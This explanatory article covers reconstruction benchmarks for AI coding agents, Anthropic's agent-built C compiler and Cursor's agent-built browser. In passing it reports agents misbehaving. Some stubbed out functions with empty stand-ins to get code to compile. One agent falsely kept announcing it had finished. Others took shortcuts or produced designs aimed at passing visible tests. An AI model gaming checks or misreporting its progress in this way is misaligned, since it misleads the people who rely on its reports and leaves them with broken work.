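# Testing AI systems by having them rebuild large software: C compilers, browsers and other whole programs

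## What it means to test an AI system by having it rebuild software

A reconstruction benchmark tests an AI system by having it rebuild a whole existing program, called the *reference program*, and scoring it on whether the result behaves like the original. The reference program can be a small command-line tool, a database, a C compiler or a web browser. The system normally can't see the reference program's source code (the text programmers write, which other software turns into something a computer can run). It gets some mix of a manual, examples and a working copy of the program, and has to write its own source code.

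Benchmarks that have AI systems rebuild dozens or hundreds of programs date from 2026. Over roughly the three years before that, tests of AI programming grew from single bug fixes to whole projects.

### The parts, using a calendar program

`cal` is a small utility that has come with Unix systems since the 1970s. The command `cal 2 2024` prints February 2024 as a grid of days. Suppose somebody wants to know whether an AI system can rebuild `cal`.

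The system being tested is an *agent*, a language model that runs commands, edits files and works through many steps without human intervention. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, starts its sessions and runs the tests. The harness executes each command the model writes and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. The choice of harness can affect results considerably. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents write Python libraries, Gemini 3 Pro got stuck in a loop so often in the usual harness that the researchers ran it in a different one. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, even when a results table names only the model.

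The *test suite* is a collection of inputs with the outputs or effects that a correct program must produce. For `cal`, one test might run `cal 2 2024` and check that the output has 29 days. Another might run `cal 2 1900` and check for 28, because century years have no leap day unless they are divisible by 400. A third might pass 13 as the month and check for an error message.

On most Unix systems, `cal 9 1752` prints a grid that jumps from the 2nd to the 14th, because Britain dropped eleven days that September when it changed calendars. An agent told only to "write a program that prints a calendar" would be unlikely to guess this, but an agent with a working copy of `cal` can run the command and look. The working copy serves as an *oracle*, a source of correct answers for new inputs. Test writers can use it too, by running it on any input they like and recording the output, without working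 out any calendars themselves.

If the agent could see every test, it could pass them all with a lookup table that stored forty inputs and their outputs, without doing any calendar arithmetic. So benchmark designers keep *hidden tests*, which the agent never sees while it works. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites lookup tables as the reason for the hidden tests in its *MirrorCode* benchmark.

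The last term is *saturation*, when scores on a benchmark are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems or shows progress. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of bug-fixing tasks. On NL2Repo-Bench, the same two models score 75.3% and 56.8%. The 0.2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is almost no help in choosing between them, but the 18.5-point gap on NL2Repo-Bench is fairly useful. A benchmark made up only of programs like `cal` would presumably be saturated already.

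### Fixing, translating and inventing

Three other jobs look a lot like reconstruction, and success at one of them is weaker evidence about the others than it may seem.

In a bug-fixing task, somebody reports, for example, that `cal 2 1900` prints 29 days. The agent has all the source code, finds the line with the leap-year rule and corrects it. Finding the faulty line can be very hard in a large project, but other people have already made nearly all the decisions: the language, the division into files and how the parts connect. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, and the human fixes averaged 32.8 lines.

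An agent *translating* software produces a whole program, but it can read the original source as it works. The most prominent example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to release memory at the right moment, and mistakes in doing this kept making Bun crash or leak memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how he had copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in eleven days that May.

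Sumner began by talking with Claude for about three hours about which Rust pattern should replace which Zig pattern, and turned the result into a written guide. He tried the process on three files, then ran it on the other 1,400 or so. For each file, one Claude wrote the Rust version, two more looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections, with up to 64 of them working at once. None of the code ran at first, because the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a queue. Some agents, told to get the code to compile, replaced the offending functions with empty stand-ins until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. The next step was to run Bun's own test suite, which has around a million individual checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it worked equally well on the Rust and Zig versions. Two days after the first full run, failing test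 files had dropped from 972 to 23, and by 14 May the suite passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

This is an impressive amount of work, but it isn't reconstruction. Sumner wanted Rust code that looked like a mechanical conversion of the Zig, and an agent that didn't know what a function should do in an odd case could read the original function. In the `cal` example, the eleven missing days would be in the source, probably with a comment. So the port is evidence that agents can stay careful across half a million lines, but much weaker evidence that they can find out for themselves how a program behaves, or design one.

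Sumner, whose account this is, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, made an independent check. He searched the copy of Anthropic's product Claude Code on his own machine and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it (Willison, 2026). This shows that the new version is in use, but not that it is correct. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from May, relays complaints that the developers had adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that new bugs had appeared. A report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), says that nobody deleted or skipped any tests, which doesn't quite answer the complaint that some were changed. The same report gives the cost as about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, compared with Sumner's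 estimate of three developers working for a year. It also counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke), all since fixed according to the team. That is a small number for a program of this size, but the test suite presumably missed them, so a benchmark that used only this suite would have given the port full marks.

When an AI system builds something new from a request, there is no right answer to test against until the person who asked settles the details. If the request is for a terminal calendar, for example, that person has to decide whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday and whether September 1752 has 19 days or 30. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to test this kind of work by giving an agent a deliberately vague request and letting it question a simulated user. Each of the 480 tasks is based on a real program. Peng and colleagues derived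 a precise specification from the program, hid parts of it, and allowed the simulated user to answer only from the hidden parts. They did this because if a vague request is simply made up, a failure may be the fault of the request rather than the agent. This is a sensible solution, but it means that the agent is still rebuilding existing software, only with less information at the start.

### How the earlier benchmarks led here

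SWE-bench, in 2023, set the pattern of taking tasks from real projects and letting the projects' own tests do the marking. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The model got the issue and the complete code. The best one at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. (Some of the tests also turned out to demand things that the issue never mentioned, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, point out.)

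The first change was to stop giving the model existing code. *DevBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead gave it a requirements document, diagrams of the program's parts and the calls between them, and a list of files to write one by one. (The current version of the paper, *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle*, renames the benchmark DevEval.) The 22 projects were tiny, with the Python ones averaging 276 lines, but GPT-4-Turbo still passed fewer than 10% of the tests.

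Nine months later Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Commit0*, moved to 54 libraries in real use. A library is a package of functions for other programs to call. They emptied the body of every public function, deleted the private helper functions, and asked the agent to write the missing code. This was easier than the earlier task in one respect, because the agent kept the file layout, the names and inputs of the public functions, and a set of tests that it could run as often as it liked. But the targets were far bigger, with over 1,300 functions in some cases. On the 16 easier libraries the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed about 29% of the tests, though its results varied widely between libraries. It passed 179 of 215 tests for a small caching library and none of 5,663 for one that handles languages and date formats.

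NL2Repo-Bench, published in December 2025, gives the agent neither the code shell nor the tests. The agent starts in an empty folder with one document, about 18,800 tokens long on average (a token is a word or a piece of one), and must produce a working Python library. The original project's hidden tests then check the library, and the best agents passed around 40% of those tests. The paper claims that the agent gets no scaffolding and no function signatures (a signature is a function's name with its inputs and outputs). This seems overstated, because the document describes the shell in prose, including the expected directory structure and the signature of every function that the tests use. The function descriptions are based on an inventory that the annotators extracted automatically from the original code.

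The hidden tests in NL2Repo-Bench call functions inside the library by name. Suppose a test for `cal` calls a function named `days_in_month`. If the agent has written a working version but named it `month_length`, the test fails. Any benchmark that marks this way must specify what the agent should call things and where to put them, which gives away a good part of the design.

The 2026 benchmarks avoid this problem by testing the program from the outside. A test runs `cal 2 1900` as a user would and compares the output with the original program's. The result doesn't depend on the agent's function names, file layout or programming language. Yang and colleagues' ProgramBench, which has 200 programs to rebuild, works this way, as does Epoch AI's MirrorCode. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks never tested design, because the agent was always filling in someone else's outline.

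Successive benchmarks in this sequence mostly give the agent less help, but ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program, which SWE-bench, DevBench, Commit0 and NL2Repo-Bench did not. The agent no longer has a design to follow, but it can run the program to find out what the correct behavior is. Whether the task is harder overall depends on how well the agent chooses what to try.

### Why the method appeals, and where it may run out

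The obvious appeal of these tests is the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues wanted tasks beyond what one expert could manage, and pointed out that large libraries often take hundreds of engineers years to build. Epoch AI believes that a person without AI help would need months to rebuild the most complex programs in MirrorCode.

Tasks of that size are usually hard to grade because somebody has to decide what counts as a good result. When the task is to rebuild an existing program, the standard is the original program's behavior, down to the eleven missing days. DevBench, by contrast, included a task to design a program. A design has no single right answer, so Li and colleagues had another language model judge the results against general principles such as readability and modularity.

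Once correct behaviour is settled, a machine can do the scoring. ProgramBench has 248,853 tests, too many for any panel of reviewers to work through for each new model. Testers also don't have to solve a task themselves to find out whether an agent has solved it, which is an advantage if agents become better than the people who test them.

These tests require a program that somebody has already written, which leaves two questions open. One is what will be left to measure when agents can routinely rebuild existing programs, as they can now fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The other concerns software that has no tests and no working copy to consult, which includes nearly all software that nobody has built yet.

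## Two large builds: a C compiler and a web browser

In early 2026 two groups of agents each wrote a very large program with little human help along the way. One group wrote a C compiler in an experiment at Anthropic, and the other wrote a web browser at Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. Both programs had public source code, so other programmers could try them, and their findings are at least as useful as the original announcements.

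### What a compiler does

C is the language of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and of many databases. A processor can't run C directly, so a compiler translates it into instructions that the processor can run. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of Anthropic's compiler, divides the job into four stages:

- The preprocessor pastes in shared files and expands abbreviations.
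- The compiler proper turns the resulting C into assembly language, which is a readable form of the processor's instructions.
- The assembler turns the assembly language into binary code, one file at a time.
- The linker joins the binary files into a single program and connects the references between them.

People use "compiler" both for the whole chain and for the second stage. The difference matters here because Anthropic's agents did much better on the second stage than on the last two.

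Chris Lattner (2026) argues in *The Claude C Compiler* that compilers have much less room for error than most programs, because one wrong step can silently produce faulty versions of other people's programs. In such a *miscompilation*, the source code is correct and the compiler reports no error, but the finished program does the wrong thing.

### Sixteen agents in a loop

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. He asked for a compiler that used no outside libraries, accepted the same input as GCC (the standard free C compiler), supported several kinds of processor and could compile the Linux kernel. He specified parts of the design but not how to implement them.

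Left to itself, an agent with a job this size does part of it and then stops to wait for instructions. Carlini's harness dealt with this by running the agent in an endless loop. It started a session with a fixed prompt, waited for the session to finish, and started another with the same prompt. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and carry on until the compiler was perfect. (One agent did get out, by accidentally killing the process that ran its own loop.)

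Sixteen of these loops ran at once on a shared code repository managed by Git, a program that records every change. Each session began in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. Before starting a task, an agent claimed it by adding a text file to the `current_tasks` folder, such as `parse_if_statement.txt` for work on C's `if` statements. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted the first file and the second agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim file.

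The agents had no manager and no way to message each other, and mostly took whatever looked like the next obvious problem. A new session had no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes in the repository for later sessions.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. An unsupervised agent will work towards passing whatever tests it is given, so a mistake in a test can lead it to solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs, and added new tests when he noticed the agents making a particular kind of mistake.

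Carlini also had to change how the tests reported their results, because thousands of lines of output, which a person could skim, would take up space a language model needs for the task. The harness therefore printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file, with the word ERROR on the same line as each explanation so that an agent could search for it. Agents also can't track time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini gave them a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent got the same sample on every run, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they still covered the whole suite.

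Towards the end, new features began to break old ones frequently, so Carlini set up *continuous integration*, a standard practice of running automatic checks on every change. He enforced it strictly so that agents couldn't add code that broke what already worked.

Some agents had special jobs. One merged duplicate code, because language models often write a function that already exists elsewhere in the project. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced, the overall design and the documentation.

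### How the kernel stalled the agents, and how GCC got them moving

Sixteen agents are useful when each has a separate task. Early on, hundreds of tests were failing, so each agent could work on a different one. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program, such as the databases SQLite and Redis.

Compiling the Linux kernel was different because it is one enormous task. All sixteen of Carlini's agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote each other's fixes, so they made about as much progress as one agent would have.

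He worked around this problem by using GCC as an oracle. GCC can compile the kernel correctly, and a linker can join files from two compilers into one program. So the harness compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of the kernel, with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the fault was somewhere in the selection, and the harness could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC.

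Suppose the kernel had only eight files, and the new compiler got file 6 wrong. The search might go like this:

| Build | Files from the new compiler | Files from GCC | Does the kernel work? | Where the fault can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | No | 3, 6 or 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | 6 or 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | No | 6 |

After three builds, the agent has narrowed the search to one file. If the first selection had been files 1, 2 and 4, the kernel would have worked, and that build would have ruled out all three. Even in the kernel configuration that harshanu.space tested, which has 2,844 C files, repeated halving finds a single faulty file in at most 12 builds.

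The random selection let the agents work in parallel again. If files 2 and 6 are both faulty, one agent's selection may include just one of them and another agent's just the other, so each agent has a different bug to fix.

This simple search fails when two files cause a crash only in combination. Suppose the kernel works when the new compiler handles either file 3 or file 6, but crashes when it handles both. Build 1 fails, and then files 3, 6 and 7 all pass when tested alone. For these cases Carlini needed *delta debugging*, which means shrinking a failing combination step by step for as long as it keeps failing. Here the kernel still crashes when file 7 goes back to GCC, but works when either file 3 or file 6 does, so the problem must be the combination of those two files.

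In the `cal` example, the oracle gave the agent the correct output for a given input. Comparing against GCC's output would have been much less useful here, because two good compilers can translate the same C into quite different instructions. Instead, the agents used GCC to produce correctly compiled parts of the kernel, which let them test the parts compiled by their own compiler a few at a time. This only works if a compiler that can build the whole kernel already exists.

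### The finished compiler

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The compiler is about 100,000 lines long, so the agents wrote around 1,400 tokens for each line of the final code. Most of their output was presumably reasoning, commands and code they later replaced.

The agents had no internet access, and the compiler uses only Rust's standard library. According to Carlini, it builds a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles SQLite, Redis, the PostgreSQL database, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

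Carlini is open about the problems:

- **It needs GCC to start Linux on x86.** These processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The new compiler's version came to more than 60, so it hands this part to GCC. Carlini calls this cheating. ARM and RISC-V don't have the problem.
- **Its assembler and linker are unreliable.** The agents started on these last, and Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration video.
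- **The programs it produces are slow.** Carlini found them less efficient than GCC's output even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. (An optimisation is a change that makes the compiled program faster or smaller without changing what it does.)

He tried hard to fix several of the limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

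Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile the kernel. This is probably fast progress, but Carlini gives no scores for the earlier attempts. He also doesn't say whether the older models had the same tests, the same budget or the GCC oracle, so some of the improvement could have come from his harness.

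### What happened when other people tried it

The first bug report on the public repository was that the compiler couldn't compile "Hello, world", the traditional first program for beginners. According to harshanu.space, the example in the project's instructions failed on new installations of two common Linux systems because the compiler looked in the wrong place for a standard file. The mistake was small and easy to fix, but the agents were unlikely to notice it because they had presumably always worked in containers where the file was in the expected place.

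The kernel claim held up only in part. In harshanu.space's test, the new compiler compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,784 broken references and produced no kernel. The site attributes this to faulty entries that the compiler writes for the linker. Writing those entries is normally the assembler's job, and Carlini had warned about the assembler and used GCC's in his video, so the failure doesn't necessarily contradict him. But anyone who took "can build Linux" to mean that the new compiler does every stage by itself would have been misled.

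In harshanu.space's results, SQLite ran 737 times slower when built with the new compiler than with unoptimised GCC, taking 2 hours 6 minutes instead of 10.3 seconds to complete 42 database operations. A single query accounted for 7,432 seconds of that, nearly all of it. The other 41 operations used roughly 90 seconds of processor time, compared with about 10 for GCC, so a fairer summary is that SQLite ran about nine times slower except on that one query. Inserting 100,000 rows was only 1.7 times slower.

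harshanu.space's explanation for the exception can't be right. The query, which looks for rows whose value doesn't appear in a second table, took 0.047 seconds with GCC's version and about 158,000 times as long with the new compiler's. The site estimates that each step is about four times slower, with another factor of two or three for poor use of the processor's fast memory, and says that this compounds over a billion steps. But if every step takes 12 times as long, a billion steps also take only 12 times as long. An ordinary processor core also couldn't get through a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, so GCC's version must have used a quicker method. It's more likely that the new compiler mistranslated some part of SQLite and made it choose a much slower way of reaching the same answer, though harshanu.space doesn't test this. That would be a correctness bug that comparing the query results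 would never reveal.

The site also found that the new compiler ignores requests to optimise, producing byte-for-byte identical output whether or not the user asks for faster code. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* reports a much better result. On a program that simulates a simple theoretical computer, the new compiler's code ran 12% faster than unoptimised GCC's and 2.76 times slower than GCC's at a standard optimisation level. Carlini's statement about speed therefore understates the compiler's performance on some programs and greatly overstates it on others.

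**Correctness.** John Regehr (2026) leads the research group that wrote Csmith and YARPGen, which test compilers with randomly generated C programs. YARPGen predicts what each of its programs should print, but Csmith doesn't, so testers compile its programs with two compilers and look for differences in behaviour. Someone had already tried both tools on the new compiler and reported that it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

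Regehr ran YARPGen and shrank each failing program to a few lines. One of them divides 3,357,492,005 by three. That number fits in 32 bits, but the same bits read as a signed number (one that can be negative) give −937,475,291. Most of the bugs he found were similar, with the compiler mishandling whether a number was signed or how many bits it had.

He then gave the small failing programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to fix the compiler. Codex could use GCC and another established compiler for comparison but got no further guidance. After 11 fixes, tests with about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs found no miscompilations.

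The compiler passed 99% of the tests in established suites but still got 14% of one set of unfamiliar programs wrong. Lattner had predicted that it wouldn't work well beyond its test suite, because several of its design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests. Regehr thought the design could easily have been too specialised to repair, but 11 fairly small fixes were enough. His evidence covers only the parts of C that the two tools generate, and he expects more bugs elsewhere. Still, it suggests that Carlini's tests may account for some of what he took to be the model's limit.

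Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by someone who has written commercial compilers, found that the new compiler often accepts programs it should reject, a fault that Csmith and YARPGen can't detect. The compiler handles some very obscure features of C, but it also lets a programmer do arithmetic on a `struct` (a bundle of several values), for example, or declare two things with the same name in the same place. Shape of Code attributes this to the training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. The tests seem at least as likely a cause. The large programs that Carlini used as targets are all valid C, so a compiler that never checks for these errors will do just as well on them. Carlini could easily have added an existing free collection of tests for such errors.

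The same review found that the code for a common optimisation, which avoids calculating the same thing twice, had no effect on the programs the reviewer compiled. An optimisation that does nothing will still pass tests that only check what a program prints.

**Design.** Lattner, who built GCC's main rival, Clang, read the repository's history and found that the basic structure was in place from the first major change, with good design documents for each part. He compares the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and calls that remarkable. But he sees nothing new in it, since the structure and many of the names closely follow LLVM, the system underneath Clang. He thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust.

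Shape of Code raised the same suspicion, but a search for some of the code's comments found no matches elsewhere. That rules out the crudest kind of copying, but a translation into another programming language might not keep the original comments. Cutting off internet access during the project doesn't rule out copying from memory, because the model had seen many C compilers in training.

### Cursor's browser

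A browser reads a page's HTML (its text and structure) and CSS (the rules for its appearance), works out where everything should go, draws it, and runs any JavaScript on the page. Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began building a browser called FastRender with AI models in November 2025 as a side project. He told Simon Willison in an interview that he chose a browser because it has many parts that must work together, detailed public specifications, and output that anyone can judge by looking at it (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026).

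Lin first tried a single agent, which lost track of what it was doing and kept announcing that it had finished. He then set up a team of agents with equal roles that coordinated through a shared file. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the January post that announced the browser, explains why this failed. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

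Carlini's sixteen agents were also equals and used locks, apparently without this trouble. One likely reason is that each task had its own lock, so an agent that forgot to release one blocked only that task, while at Cursor one forgotten lock could hold up every agent. For most of the project, Carlini's agents also had a long list of failing tests to choose from, so they needed less planning.

Lin eventually gave the agents different roles. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer account from February, describes the final arrangement. A planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It hands out tasks and can pass a section of the project to a sub-planner, which can do the same. Workers each take one task, do it in their own copy of the code, and send back a report with any concerns or discoveries. They don't communicate with each other. Lin mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.2,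 because Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

At its peak, the system ran about 2,000 agents on several large machines, with around 300 on each. It ran for about a week without intervention and produced over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. The repository had nearly 30,000 commits, or saved changes, by the time of Willison's interview. Lin's figure of about 1,000 commits an hour must be a brief peak, since a full week at that rate would have produced 168,000 commits.

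People couldn't steer the agents during a run, but they rewrote the instructions between runs. The first version, a simple browser without JavaScript, had a structure unsuited to growing into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial specification. At another point the agents worked extensively on obscure features of the web standards, because people had told them to implement the standards without saying which parts mattered most.

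Carlini blocked changes that broke something, whereas Lin, at Cursor, let agents save code with minor errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin had found that with hundreds of agents, requiring perfect code at every step brought work to a halt, because many agents would try to fix the same small error and get in each other's way. He says that the number of errors stayed small and steady, but that the code needs a final pass to produce a clean version for release.

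### Whether the browser worked

Cursor announced the browser in January. Two days later, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the previous 100 commits that the programmer tried compiled cleanly either. The announcement included a video but no build instructions, and it never quite claimed that the browser worked. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported a week later that agents could "mostly" stay on task for days on a project like this.

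embedding-shapes also suspected that the agents had never tried to compile their code. That part seems to be wrong. Lin describes hundreds of agents compiling at once and overloading the machine's disk, and his tolerance for small errors would explain why so many commits were broken. The main complaint was fair, though. If a project always has a few errors somewhere, then at any given moment it may not run at all, and Cursor had published it at one of those moments.

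The build instructions appeared within a few days. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. His own site was readable but repeated a closing quotation mark several times. He was impressed, and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

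The browser still relied on a lot of borrowed code. It used Skia to draw graphics and HarfBuzz to arrange letters into lines of text, as many projects would. It also included a modified copy of Taffy, a library that handles two of the main ways to lay out a web page, and layout is a large part of a browser engine's job. One agent added QuickJS, a complete JavaScript engine, rather than wait for other agents to finish writing the browser's own. Another agent turned JavaScript off, so the pages in Lin's demonstration ran without it.

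Lin had asked for a browser "from scratch" without saying which libraries that ruled out, and he accepts that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves. He says that listing the forbidden libraries fixed the problem in a later run. Carlini's agents had a clear rule against dependencies from the start.

A standard way to measure how well a browser works is to run web-platform-tests, a large shared test suite that runs in every browser. Servo, a browser engine written in Rust, publishes its results. Servo's *WPT Pass Rates* counts a simple test as 1 if it passes and a test with several parts as the fraction that pass, so seven parts out of ten would earn 0.7. Neither of Lin's two accounts gives a score for FastRender on these tests. It would probably have been low, since many of the tests are written in JavaScript. But people would have learned more from even a low score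 than from a video, and developers could have tried to beat it with a later version.

### What would make either build a benchmark

Carlini says that he designed the compiler project as a capability benchmark, and it loosely is one, since he has given the same job to several models. But if a new model wrote a better compiler, it might be because the model was more capable, or because it had the GCC oracle from the first day, tests that Carlini added after watching Opus 4.6 fail, or twice the budget. To tell these explanations apart, he would have to fix the prompt, harness, tests and spending limit in advance and leave them unchanged while the agents worked. That would have produced a worse compiler, because much of his contribution was to notice what was going wrong and change the setup.

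The compiler project also had no hidden tests. Carlini's agents could see the test suites during their two weeks of work, so the 99% mostly shows that they could fix the failures they were shown. Regehr's tools are one way to supply hidden tests, because they can generate any number of new programs after the agents have finished. On the early results, the compiler would have scored about 86% with Csmith and 95% with YARPGen. Those figures are rough because each comes from only 101 programs, but the agents could not have prepared for those programs.

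Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as the agent's own work. The compiler can start Linux on x86 only if it is allowed to call GCC for the 16-bit code. Similarly, the browser's result depends on whether using Taffy is allowed. When people set the rules after seeing the result, they tend to choose ones that fit the opinion they already have, as happened in much of the argument over "from scratch".

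Even with all of this in place, one run on one program would be weak evidence. The agents might do better or worse on a second attempt, and neither Carlini nor Lin reports repeated runs under the same conditions. Compilers may also suit language models unusually well. Lattner points out that they have a clear, layered structure and definite tests of whether something works, and there are plenty of them to learn from. A model that can write a C compiler might still do badly on a program with a messier design and fewer similar programs published, so it needs to be tested on a range of programs under the same rules.

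## Setting the task: the target program and what the agent is given

The designer of a reconstruction benchmark has to decide which program the agent will rebuild, how large that program is, what the agent can see of it, which language the agent must write in, whether the agent can use the internet, and when it must stop. These choices affect what a good score means.

### How ProgramBench turns a repository into a task

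Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard published ProgramBench in May 2026. Preparing its 200 programs by hand would have been slow, so Yang and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 do most of the work. One of the programs is jq, a command-line tool for searching and rearranging data in JSON, a common text format. For a program like jq, the preparation has five steps:

1. Find a repository that yields an executable, which is a file that runs as a program without its source code. The researchers looked mainly for projects in compiled languages such as C, Go and Rust.
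2. Compile the program. The preparing agent reads the project's instructions, installs what it needs and saves the commands that worked.
3. Write the hidden tests, while the source code is still there to consult.
4. Strip out the source code and the project's own tests, leaving only the documentation that explains how to use the program.
5. Put the documentation and the executable in a fresh container, and make the executable run-only. The agent being tested can run jq but can't open the file, because tools such as Ghidra can turn an executable back into something close to source code.

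In an early version, the preparing agent compiled the program and then deleted the source code in the same container. It often missed caches and half-built files, which the agents being tested then found. Yang and colleagues fixed this by using a fresh container that keeps only the executable from the compiling step. They also wipe the project's Git history, since it can reveal the project's name and web address.

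The researchers give the agents some of the files that the tests use as input. An agent without internet access may have no way to produce a suitable photograph, sound file or spreadsheet, so the researchers supply these, along with samples of unusual file formats. They don't supply ordinary text files, so an agent rebuilding the PHP interpreter, for example, has to write its own PHP test scripts.

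The main advantage of this pipeline is that it has few requirements for a project. The project doesn't need tests, and 59 of the 200 had none. It must work offline, which ruled out a chess program that finds opponents on lichess.org. Eighteen networking tools still qualified because the agent can run a server and a client on the same machine.

Accepting any program that compiles has shaped the collection, though. By the researchers' categories, 79 of the programs are command-line utilities and 60 are developer tools, while only 6 are programming languages or command shells. Famous programs such as FFmpeg and PHP are therefore not typical of the tasks.

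### MirrorCode's smaller, vetted set

MirrorCode has only 25 programs. Epoch AI developed it with METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The programs all run from the command line and include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics. One is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Epoch AI has published 22 of the programs and keeps the other three private.

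The agent gets the documentation and a run-only copy of the program, as in ProgramBench, and can run the copy with any input. It also gets a large set of sample tests. Epoch AI hides the remaining tests, which make up 34% of the total on average. A tool runs the agent's program on the sample tests and reports the results without ending the session.

The two groups also chose their programs differently. According to Yang and colleagues, an early version of MirrorCode used four programs that its developers had checked by hand, keeping only those that a human engineer could plausibly rebuild under similar conditions. Yang and colleagues decided against such vetting. They treat everything the original program does consistently as part of the task, because the agent can run the same command and see the result. They had tried to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of the implementation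 but found it too subjective. For example, the eighth decimal place of a calculation may be essential in a program that plots a satellite's path but irrelevant elsewhere.

Their argument shows that the agent could learn how the program handles any input, but not that it would have a good reason to try every input. In the `cal` example, an agent could run the program for every month of every year and find the missing days of September 1752, but a larger program has far too many possible inputs for that. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 projects and found none with supported behaviour that was completely absent from the material the agent starts with. That is reassuring about whole features, but less so about odd cases within them. If only a perfect copy counts as success, one obscure case can make a task practically impossible, so the hand-checking seems worthwhile, even though it leaves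 MirrorCode with an eighth as many programs.

### How large the program should be

Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who developed most of MirrorCode, wanted a single setup whose difficulty he could raise as far as he liked. With most benchmarks, someone has to invent a harder kind of question once models catch up. MirrorCode is designed so that the difficulty can be raised by choosing a larger program and keeping everything else the same.

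In a podcast interview published by Epoch AI, Adamczewski described how large the target programs could get. The smallest are utilities like `dirname`, which takes the path of a file and prints the folder part. These may have only 10 or 100 lines. A converter for CommonMark, a precise definition of the Markdown text format, has about 16,000 lines of C. Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024, is near the top of the current range at roughly 100,000 lines. Beyond that range, he mentioned the Linux kernel and the most complicated compilers, which have tens of millions of lines.

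The lower part of this range has already proved useful. Models could do many of the early tasks before Epoch AI released the benchmark, and its leaderboard now uses only the 15 medium and large programs. The top of the range is more doubtful. Unlike a command-line program, a kernel starts a machine, controls the hardware and shares out memory, so comparing printed text would test very little of it. To include the kernel, the designers would have to change the setup as well as the program.

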